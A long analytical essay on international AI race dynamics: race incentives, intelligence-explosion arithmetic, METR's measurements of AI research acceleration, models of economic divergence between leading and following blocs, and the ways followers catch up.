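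Let p be the probability that the rival will race. Holding back is worth 10(1 − p) and racing is worth 2(1 − p) + p, so a state should hold back as long as p is below 8/9. This reassuringly high threshold depends on the state valuing racing alone at 2. If a state values racing alone at 9, it should hold back only when p is below 1/2. If it values racing alone at more than 10, it should race whatever its rival does, and the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

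People who favour racing would put that number high because they think an American victory would go well. The leaders who make the decision might also put it higher than their citizens would, because an ambitious president or general secretary could see extreme power at home as a benefit of winning, even though it endangers the public.

Katzke and Futerman give another example in which racing is the rational choice for a government that cares only about national survival. In it, American leaders think they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if they don't, with results they consider equally bad. They therefore build it, but if a verified agreement brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent, they would do better to wait. Their argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is strong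 against anyone who treats racing as the safe option, but it cannot show that restraint is possible without an agreement each side can check.

Whether a race would lead to war is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. James Fearon, a political scientist they cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If he is right, states have less reason to race or to attack a rival's project.

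### Whether there is a finish line

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, disputes the idea that AI competition is a single race with one winner. He separates it into several parts, including the best models, computing power, the spread of each country's technology abroad, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. The United States leads in models and computing power, although its lead in models has narrowed. China could lead in supplying cheaper models to the rest of the world and in putting AI into machines. Kahl thinks this became more likely when the American government agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy a more powerful chip. The result would be an uneven "bipolarity", with two AI powers that have different strengths.

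The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, accepts that AI matters but doubts that it will give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. He would rather countries try to "win the AI future" by building power plants, reviving manufacturing and getting people to use the technology.

Kahl's account fits the competition of 2026 well. It would fit much less well if AI became able to design robots, run factories and improve chips, because a lead in models could then bring a lead in everything else. Katzke and Futerman agree with Kahl about the gradual case, in which countries keep rough parity. They differ from him only in taking seriously a sudden jump that would give one side everything.

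### One national project or several suppliers

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. A government that merged or nationalised its companies' projects would end the race between them and could pool their resources. On Kahl's figures, a project that took over all of American firms' AI computing power would have more than twice as much as everyone else combined. The project would have to take that capacity from the firms' customers, but no other step a government could take alone would do as much to produce a single winner.

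A merged project would have weaknesses too. Katzke and Futerman argue that strict secrecy could drive away talented researchers and that centralised facilities would be easier to destroy in one attack. A merged project would also leave its leaders with no domestic rival. Some researchers have instead proposed an international monopoly on advanced AI, similar to early plans to control atomic energy. This would still create a single dominant developer, but by agreement and under the control of more than one country.

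In 2026, the American government behaved like a customer that wants several suppliers. It replaced Anthropic with OpenAI at the Pentagon and planned a working group with the leading AI companies and cloud providers. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that governments will turn to open-weight models because no vendor can withdraw a model that the government holds itself. Raschka measured a gap of about three months between open and closed models, so Grogan overstates how completely open models have caught up. But a government that has just quarrelled with a supplier may accept a slightly worse model in return for control.

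The cryptography case suggests an arrangement between merger and open competition. OpenAI and Anthropic remain rivals, but they and the government share knowledge that they keep from everyone else. If governments continue in this way, one country will be more likely to dominate, but one company will be less likely to, since governments have reason to keep its competitors in business. A serious enough scare could still persuade governments to merge the companies, and the scare would probably come when a lead seemed to matter most.

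## How a lead could grow when AI does AI research

A company that is ahead in AI might use its models to get further ahead. If the models can do AI research, better models lead to more research, which leads to better models. Diminishing returns work against this loop, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Whether the loop leads to an intelligence explosion depends on which effect is stronger.

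### When the loop accelerates

Eth and Davidson (2025) ask in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* whether AI could set off runaway progress by improving software alone, without more chips. Software becomes twice as efficient when a developer can get the same results with half the computing power.

If AI already does all the research and efficiency doubles, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research goes roughly twice as fast. The next doubling will come sooner than the last one if it takes less than twice as much research, and later if it takes more.

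The returns to software research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Each doubling takes 2 to the power 1/r times as much research as the one before, and the AI researchers do that research at twice the speed:

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling |
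|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times |
| 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |

Small differences in r compound with each doubling. If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes about two months when r is 1.2 and more than two years when r is 0.8.

Eth and Davidson conclude from past research that r could well be above 1, but nobody knows its value precisely. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, it has about a 58 per cent chance of being above 1. Their model also accounts for AI researchers duplicating one another's work and for a limit to software efficiency, which would eventually slow any explosion.

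### How a six-month lead becomes a two-year gap

A short lead can become a large one even if research speeds up only once. Suppose a leader is six months ahead when it automates its research and starts to move four times as fast. The follower continues at the old pace and reaches the same point six months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace.

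The table continues the example, measuring progress from the point where research becomes automatic, in months at the old pace. It assumes that each developer returns to the old pace after 48 months' worth of fast progress, perhaps because it has used up the improvements that AI researchers could find quickly.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
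| 6 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 12 | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| 18 | 54 | 48 | 6 |

The follower reaches each level of capability six months after the leader, but the gap in capability between them varies with how much progress the leader made in its latest six months. When the speed-up fades, the follower goes through the same fast period and closes most of the gap. If the leader instead progressed eight times as fast after month 6, the gap at month 12 would be 48 months' worth of progress.

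A leader whose speed-up will fade therefore has limited time to use its advantage, and keeps it only if it can use those months to stop the follower. The example also assumes that the follower repeats the leader's path with the same delay. The delay would grow if the follower had fewer chips, and shrink if it could copy the leader's work.

### Whether gradual progress could still be decisive

Katzke and Futerman think other states could keep up with a leader if progress is gradual. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrases a similar view, in which AI develops more like the Industrial Revolution. On this view, no single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, because many projects would grow together and acquire one another's technology through trade and theft, and rivals could form coalitions against the leader.

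Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that progress would be gradual but disagreed with the conclusion. If AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast as it did during the Industrial Revolution, a lead that once took thirty years to build would take between about four months and three years. Kokotajlo argued that leads of this size had historically been enough for a state to gain a decisive advantage, and that a project could maintain its lead partly by hoarding its discoveries.

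Kokotajlo's argument depends on how quickly secrets get out. Suppose a typical discovery stays secret for a year. If research becomes ten times as fast and secrets last just as long, the leader will have ten times as many discoveries that nobody else knows about. But if secrets last only a tenth as long or less, the leader will have no more than before, and the argument does not hold.

The comparison with past leads also has weaknesses. An army sent from 1939 back to 1910 would have far better weapons than its enemies, but it would soon run out of fuel and spare parts that nobody in 1910 could supply. Similarly, a leader in AI research might have designs that no factory could yet make. Kokotajlo imagined all technology speeding up, whereas the loop that Eth and Davidson describe speeds up only software, so twenty-four months of extra progress from it may be worth much less to an army than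 twenty-four months of progress in everything.

Coalitions would be a better defence against a three-year lead than against a four-month one, since governments need time to notice a threat and agree on a response. Kokotajlo later found a different problem in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed", offered an improved version and recommended leaving the original out of a review of posts from 2019. The essay still makes a good case that gradual progress does not rule out a decisive advantage, but it is not strong evidence that one is likely.

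### How much research AI can do now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tests models on tasks that people have also done and measures each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that can be checked.

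The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time too.

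The same proportional increase in time horizon does not always reflect the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Steady doubling of the time horizon therefore does not show how fast the underlying ability is growing.

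AI agents do less well on real research than the 27-hour figure suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks that the company's researchers gave to its agents. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the figures may overstate the agents' improvement if researchers got better at choosing, or understate it if they started to hand over harder tasks.

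Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these results to criticise forecasts based on METR's chart. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecasts imply tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's agents manage at work, and 41 times as long as Google's do. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of project that a company can delegate. But it doesn't show that AI contributes little to research, because much of a long project consists of short tasks.

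None of these figures measures how much faster a whole company advances because of AI. METR tried to estimate this at Anthropic, where it had access to internal data, scores for unreleased models, and staff. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

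Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that the remaining scores also fit a single large jump when Anthropic developed its Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. If so, AI may still be speeding up research, but by less than METR's central estimate.

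### What could slow the loop

A research project might need three weeks of thinking and programming and one week of computing. If AI did the thinking and programming instantly, the project would still take a week, so research could become at most four times as fast. If computing made up half of the original time, research could become at most twice as fast. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, which may leave fewer chips for the experiments they design.

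Eth and Davidson consider two such bottlenecks. Training a new AI system from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often requires an experiment that uses a lot of computing. They reply that better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed, a three-month training run can finish in six weeks, or a developer can run two experiments with the computing that one used to need. The week of computing in the example would also shrink.

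This reply works only if small experiments are informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that some algorithms may be useful only at a scale nobody has tried. A developer with a fixed number of chips could not discover those by running many small tests.

Davidson divides the loop into three links, and asks how METR's findings at Anthropic should change estimates of each:

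- **From better AI to more research labour.** This link now looks much stronger, because a moderate rise in capability produced a large increase in the amount of useful work AI could do.
- **From more labour to more effective research.** Growth in computing power had not accelerated, yet research had become about twice as fast. This contradicts the view that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. But computing power could still become the limit at a higher speed.
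- **From more effective research to better AI.** This link looks slightly stronger, since some recent progress came more easily than past experience suggested it would.

Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "still could go either way". Even without one, Davidson expects progress to become two to three times as fast if AI takes over all AI research. That would widen the gap in the six-month example, though less than a fourfold speed-up would.

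Another bottleneck is work that is hard to check. Developers have made models much better at programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training reinforces the ones that succeed. This works best when a computer can check an answer immediately, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, and Epoch cautioned that progress in other abilities might not have sped up as much.

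METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI research may suffer less from this problem than other fields, because much of it has measurable goals, such as reducing the compute needed to train a model to a given score. People can also choose the research directions and leave the rest to AI, but the more of the work AI does, the more the pace depends on how fast those people decide.

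Finally, part of the recent speed-up may come from a one-time increase in the share of computing budgets spent on reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, noted that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of those budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's figure for November still implies growth of about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not begun by then.

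### Whether the gap between developers is widening

Most of this evidence shows that research is getting faster, not that one developer is pulling ahead of the others. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that AI is doing more of their research, but if both doubled their pace, neither would gain on the other.

If AI progress speeds up, a follower that stays the same number of months behind faces a larger gap in capability. When METR's time horizons doubled every seven months, a developer three months behind could expect the leader's horizon to be about 1.35 times its own. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same delay means the leader's horizon is about 1.8 times the follower's. The gap grows even if the leader has no special advantage in automating research.

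A lead would keep growing only if the leader kept accelerating before its followers could, or if followers took longer and longer to match its earlier results. Researchers could check for this by measuring the speed-up at several companies in the same way and recording how long each follower takes to catch up to those results. Public models are a poor guide to a company's acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer when the scores of unreleased models are included.

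Secrecy makes the gap harder to measure and may help widen it. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right about the value of that information, it is hoarding discoveries in the way Kokotajlo's argument requires, though its rivals may have already made the same discoveries.

Differences in funding could also make the delay grow. The median researcher at OpenAI used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices. A poorer follower could not give its staff as much AI help, and if it had to rent a rival's model, it would pay the rival's price and might not get the best version. As AI does more of the research, a developer's pace will depend more on how many chips it can afford and less on how many talented people it can hire.

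## How an economic lead could compound

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes do not change. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one today, it will still be eight times as large in a century. In a Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson argues that AI could end this pattern by making growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises over time. A country that started ahead would then grow faster than its rivals and produce an ever larger share of the world's output.

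A country today can use its output to build more machines, but they are of little use without people to run them, and it can't quickly add people. If AI and robots could do all human work, the country could build workers too. Those workers would produce more output, which would be used to build more workers. Some would also improve the technology, so each doubling of the economy could come sooner than the last.

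### Why the larger economy pulls away

Davidson illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. Under this formula, an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its size. Suppose that k is 0.01 and that two economies start with sizes 2 and 1:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
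| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

By year 49 the larger economy is growing at 100 per cent a year and the smaller one at about 2 per cent. In year 50 the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so the formula can only describe a limited period.

The essay's notes give a less extreme example of the same effect. If two economies both grow at 3 per cent a year and one is 50 per cent larger, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the smaller one stays 14 years behind. But once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. Forethought calculates that the leader is then 128 times as large and produces more than 99 per cent of their combined output.

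### What could stop one country from outgrowing the rest

The formula treats each country's economy as isolated. Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy, so if the United States produced a quarter of the world's output and everyone had the same AI, the other countries could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce more than 70 per cent of the total. The same rise would give China two-thirds. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

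However, a bloc with a bare majority of world output would take a long time to become dominant. Under Davidson's formula, a bloc that starts with 51 per cent must grow a hundredfold before it is five times as large as the rest of the world, while one that starts with 70 per cent is 14 times as large after growing only tenfold. The bloc with the smaller lead would have to hold together, and keep its technology to itself, through far more growth.

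The leader might also depend on the countries it was trying to leave behind. Chip factories, for example, need machines from the Dutch company ASML, and anyone else would need time to learn to make them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its majority of world output, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would return to its earlier output in about 19 months. It could also end trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms. But its suppliers could bargain too. In an online discussion of the Forethought essay, Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and work with the runner-up in AI instead.

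Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. An American company that sells a robot to a German factory profits from the sale, but Germany also learns something about making robots. That knowledge reduces America's future share of world output, but the company doesn't bear that loss. For America to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to ban such sales or charge foreigners for the knowledge as well as the robot. This would be hard, because the United States might have the best AI, but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. American AI companies could earn the most by directing production in those factories, so many of the new machines would be abroad, where other governments could tax them and other engineers could take them apart.

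In the discussion, Kokotajlo doubted that copying would speed up as much as inventing, because for some months only one country might have superintelligence while engineers elsewhere still worked at human speed. Davidson thought the followers would have capable AI too, but accepted that Germany might be unable to overcome a six-month lag. Davidson also expected the followers to get equally good AI once the leader's burst of software progress faded, perhaps with years of factory-building still to go. Kokotajlo thought the leader would by then own more than half of the relevant physical capital. That depends on how quickly robots can build more robots, and neither had much evidence about that.

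Countries also have a reason to refuse to join a winning bloc. Suppose 51 out of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49. Twenty-six of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer that nobody started. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government can stop a single country from splitting. One reader objected that a government might not be able to do this if AI made a small elite rich and left everyone else with little power. In that case, the winning group could keep shrinking within one country.

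Even a country that overcame all of this might not be able to dominate others. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States can't dominate either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that the essay should have dealt with this, but replied that a country with so large an economic lead would probably find a way to disable its rivals' weapons. That may be true, but it is a claim about military technology that the arithmetic of growth does not support.

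### Space, and the case of a single company

A country could also get ahead by taking resources that nobody owns, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If countries claimed the rest in proportion to their output, their relative positions would not change, but a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose better technology gives one country 90 per cent of world output. Once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, the others will catch up and its share will fall. But if it has already claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, it will stay far ahead even after they match its technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim more than 90 per cent of these resources. Other countries would have strong reason to stop it if they saw what was at stake.

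An appendix discusses whether a single company could do the same. A company with a monopoly on the best AI would still need factories and robots. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals match its AI. If its robots and factories double every month, it will end up with $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that all the world's physical capital is worth today. But Davidson estimates that just after AGI they would double about once a year, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion.

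Davidson later decided that this calculation started too early, because the company could use the much better AI that a burst of software progress would produce. In the most plausible revised version, the company has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital, and robots that double in number every month at first and then faster. To pass $400 trillion in six months, its capital would have to double between 10 and 11 times, or about once every 17 days, and Davidson still thinks this probably would not happen.

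Davidson is more optimistic about a country's chances if it guards its technology, but calls the essay's conclusions "lightly held" and is unsure whether diffusion would keep an American-led bloc below 90 per cent of world output. Davidson also sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

### RAND's model of two blocs

Davidson's argument does not establish how strong diffusion would have to be to prevent a lead from growing. Sytsma examines this with a model of a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. The model tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI technology (x), how widely they deploy it (z), and how much hardware they have to run it (h). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader's level is about twice the follower's, and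 4.6 means it is about 100 times the follower's.

Three equations give the speed at which each gap changes:

- **Technology:** dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)
- **Deployment:** dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)
- **Hardware:** dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The gap in income per person, y, equals x + z if investment adjusts quickly and there is enough hardware. If investment adjusts slowly, y starts at 70 per cent of x + z and rises to the full amount as the leader builds more capital.

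| Symbol | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start, which lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Whether a technology gap shrinks (negative) or widens (positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How quickly the deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How quickly the hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much a country improves its AI by using it | 0 to 1 |
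| ρ | How much better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income leads to more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Diffusion enters the model mostly through λx. If λx is −0.14 and nothing else affects the technology gap, followers copy fast enough to halve it in about five years. If λx is +0.14, the gap doubles in the same time. The model uses the term min(z, h) because a country learns only from AI that it runs. If it wants to deploy more than its hardware allows, it learns only from what the hardware can run.

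### Three engines of divergence

The gap can widen without further outside help in three ways. The simplest is an intelligence explosion, which in the model means λx is positive. Any positive value eventually makes the gap grow, because no other term can cancel it within the ranges Sytsma uses.

The deployment loop can widen the technology gap even if the leader's technology leaks. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, while β and ρ are both 0.3. A technology gap of 1 pushes the deployment gap up by 0.3 a year. The deployment gap grows until it reaches 1.5, where its decay of 0.2 × 1.5 cancels the push. Learning from that extra use then adds 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 a year to the technology gap, while copying removes only 0.2, so the gap widens. With β and ρ at 0.1, learning would add only 0.05 and the gap would close. In general, the loop widens the gap when βρ is greater than λxλz.

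Hardware reinvestment becomes the main way a lead compounds when a country has too few chips, data centres or power stations to run all the AI it wants. The leader's higher income pays for more hardware, which lets it run more AI, learn more and earn more. If investment adjusts quickly, the gap widens when βμ is greater than λx × (λh + μ). If λx and λh are both −0.2, β has to be above 0.6 when μ is 0.05, but only above 0.2 when μ is 0.1. A hardware shortage can hold back a poorer follower for longer than it holds back the leader.

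Slow investment usually only delays these effects. It can't make a widening gap close when hardware is plentiful, because the technology and deployment gaps reinforce each other even before the leader has built its new factories.

### What the simulations produced

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. The gap closed in about 21 per cent of the runs. In about 28 per cent, it was on a widening path but had not reached a hundredfold difference in income after 20 years. The leader in these runs was on average only about 30 per cent richer. In 2,024 runs, or 51 per cent, the income gap reached a hundredfold. If a leader that far ahead spent a tenth of its income on hardware each year, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

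The length of the head start hardly changed how often the gap closed, because the λ values and the strength of the loops determine which way the gap eventually moves, and they stay constant throughout a run. But a longer head start did make extreme outcomes more common. With fast investment, the gap reached a hundredfold in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 per cent of runs with a 24-month head start.

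At the top of the ranges, a 24-month head start adds 2 to the technology gap and 2 to the deployment gap. With enough hardware and fast investment, this makes the leader about 55 times as rich, before any feedback or decay. Most runs began with much smaller head starts, and many with short ones still reached a hundredfold gap, so the head start does not explain the overall result.

Sytsma counted every run with a positive λx as an intelligence explosion, even if the other loops had helped. Of the 2,024 runs, 1,942 (96 per cent) met that test. Hardware reinvestment drove 80 of the others and the deployment loop drove two. The deployment loop is rare partly because wider use eventually runs into a hardware shortage, after which reinvestment becomes the main driver. According to Sytsma's summary, a hundredfold gap typically took about 10 years to develop with an explosion and 14.5 without, though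 some runs with an explosion took as little as three.

Sytsma then tested policies a follower could adopt. In these runs, the follower acts once the leader is five times as rich and keeps up the policy for the rest of the 20 years. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains. "Ecosystem containment" uses measures such as standards and purchasing rules to try to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

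| Policy | Strength | With an explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The figures for explosions depend heavily on how much Sytsma assumed a policy could do. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so a run that starts at 0.30 only drops to 0.24, and the gap keeps growing. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would prevent more of these outcomes, if such a policy exists. The figures without an explosion come from only about 80 runs.

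Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The explosion runs support this to some extent, since strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if it began early. The other runs support it less, because strong denial worked about as well whether it began early or somewhat later, and moving from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap tripled the success rate.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

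One side ended up a hundred times as rich in 51 per cent of Sytsma's runs, but this is not the probability of such a gap, because the share depends on the values chosen for λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5 per cent of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed a self-reinforcing technology gap from the start. Roughly 78 per cent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the runs in which λx was negative.

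Combining these two rates gives about 13 per cent for someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that λx is positive, and about 70 per cent for someone who thinks the chance is 90 per cent. These figures still depend on all of Sytsma's other ranges, and several of those, such as the ranges for β and ρ, have no evidence behind them. Sytsma deliberately chose wide ranges to find out what could happen under many assumptions, and says that the results are not forecasts.

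The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's work on AI research and assumed that only the leader automates its research, which makes its software improve four times as fast. In the calculation, half of the extra progress counts toward the overall quality of the leader's technology, and a quarter of that remains out of the follower's reach, so the technology gap widens by about 0.53 a year. But the model multiplies λx by the gap to get the speed at which the gap widens, so λx equals that speed only when the gap is 1, or about 2.7-fold. When the gap is 3, it widens three times as fast in the model as the calculation implies, and when it is below 1, it widens too slowly.

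If research speed doubles, which is closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic, the same calculation gives about 0.18. Even this figure assumes that no rival has sped up too.

The model also keeps every λ constant however large the gap becomes, although a follower that is very far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would generally stop growing at some very large size. The model has no allies, third countries or explicit trade in goods, so it leaves out Davidson's reasons for thinking a leader would need more than half of world output. It also assumes that AI always does what its owners want, so the simulations can show how one bloc might come to dominate another economically, but not whether an AI system could take control from both.

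Finally, AI in the model can replace human labour completely. In an appendix that relaxes this assumption, the loops that work through deployment are weaker while people still do much of the work, and approach full strength once AI does most of it. Weaker loops would probably delay divergence, which could matter a great deal if some work stays with people for decades.

### Whether economies could grow that fast

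For its income to become 100 times the follower's in 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. Few economists expect a gap anywhere near that large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast for American growth in 2050 was 2.5 per cent a year. They gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario in which AI outperforms people at many tasks by 2030 and robots can do nearly all industrial work. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was 3.5 per cent, with an 80 per cent range from 1 to 7 per cent. If one country grew at 7 per cent a year for 20 years and another at 1 per cent, the first country's economy would roughly triple relative to the second's.

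The economists may have underestimated how fast AI would improve. The scenario they thought most likely had AI completing five-day programming tasks by 2030, and METR was already measuring time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. But this casts doubt only on the 14 per cent, because the forecast of 3.5 per cent already assumes rapid AI progress. That forecast is based on other factors, such as slow adoption by businesses and the years it takes to build power stations and factories.

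Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a more formal reason for slow growth. They call tasks weak links when each is essential and no amount of one can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose that output is 1/(1/*a* + 1/*b*), where *a* and *b* are the amounts of two tasks that a country completes. If both are 2, output is 1. If AI makes *a* infinite, output rises only to 2, because *b* is still 2. Similarly, if people still had to do other essential work slowly, very cheap programming or research would make a country only somewhat richer.

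Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas allow more automation, and fitted it to American data. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy instead starts to automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These dates are uncertain, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industries had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

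World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* accepts that such bottlenecks matter but argues that fast enough automation of new tasks could overcome them. Even then, explosive growth could take decades to arrive if the feedback was only just strong enough to cause it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, it arrives only when AI takes over the last of the weak links. A country that led in AI software would therefore not pull far ahead of its rivals until it could automate the rest of its economy too, and they would have until then to catch up.

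## What lets followers catch up, and how close they are

A follower does not have to repeat all of the leader's research. It can read published papers, hire the leader's staff, train its own models on answers from the leader's models, download models that others give away, or steal what it needs. Sometimes just knowing that something can be done helps.

The Chinese company DeepSeek seems to have used several of these channels at once. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which was trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and it came close to o1 on some tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and, more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as many.

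DeepSeek's report on V3, the model underneath R1, gave a cost of less than $6 million, which many people took to be what DeepSeek spent to match o1. In their September 2026 warning about distillation, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data that they believe DeepSeek extracted from American models.

### Papers, staff and hints

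Followers can learn methods from published research. DeepSeek's papers, for example, explain how V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which Grogan considers one of the main reasons it was cheap to train. But leaders can read followers' papers too, so publication narrows a gap only if followers learn more from it than leaders do. A company can prevent this by not publishing its methods, though even a partial description may be enough for others to reproduce them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

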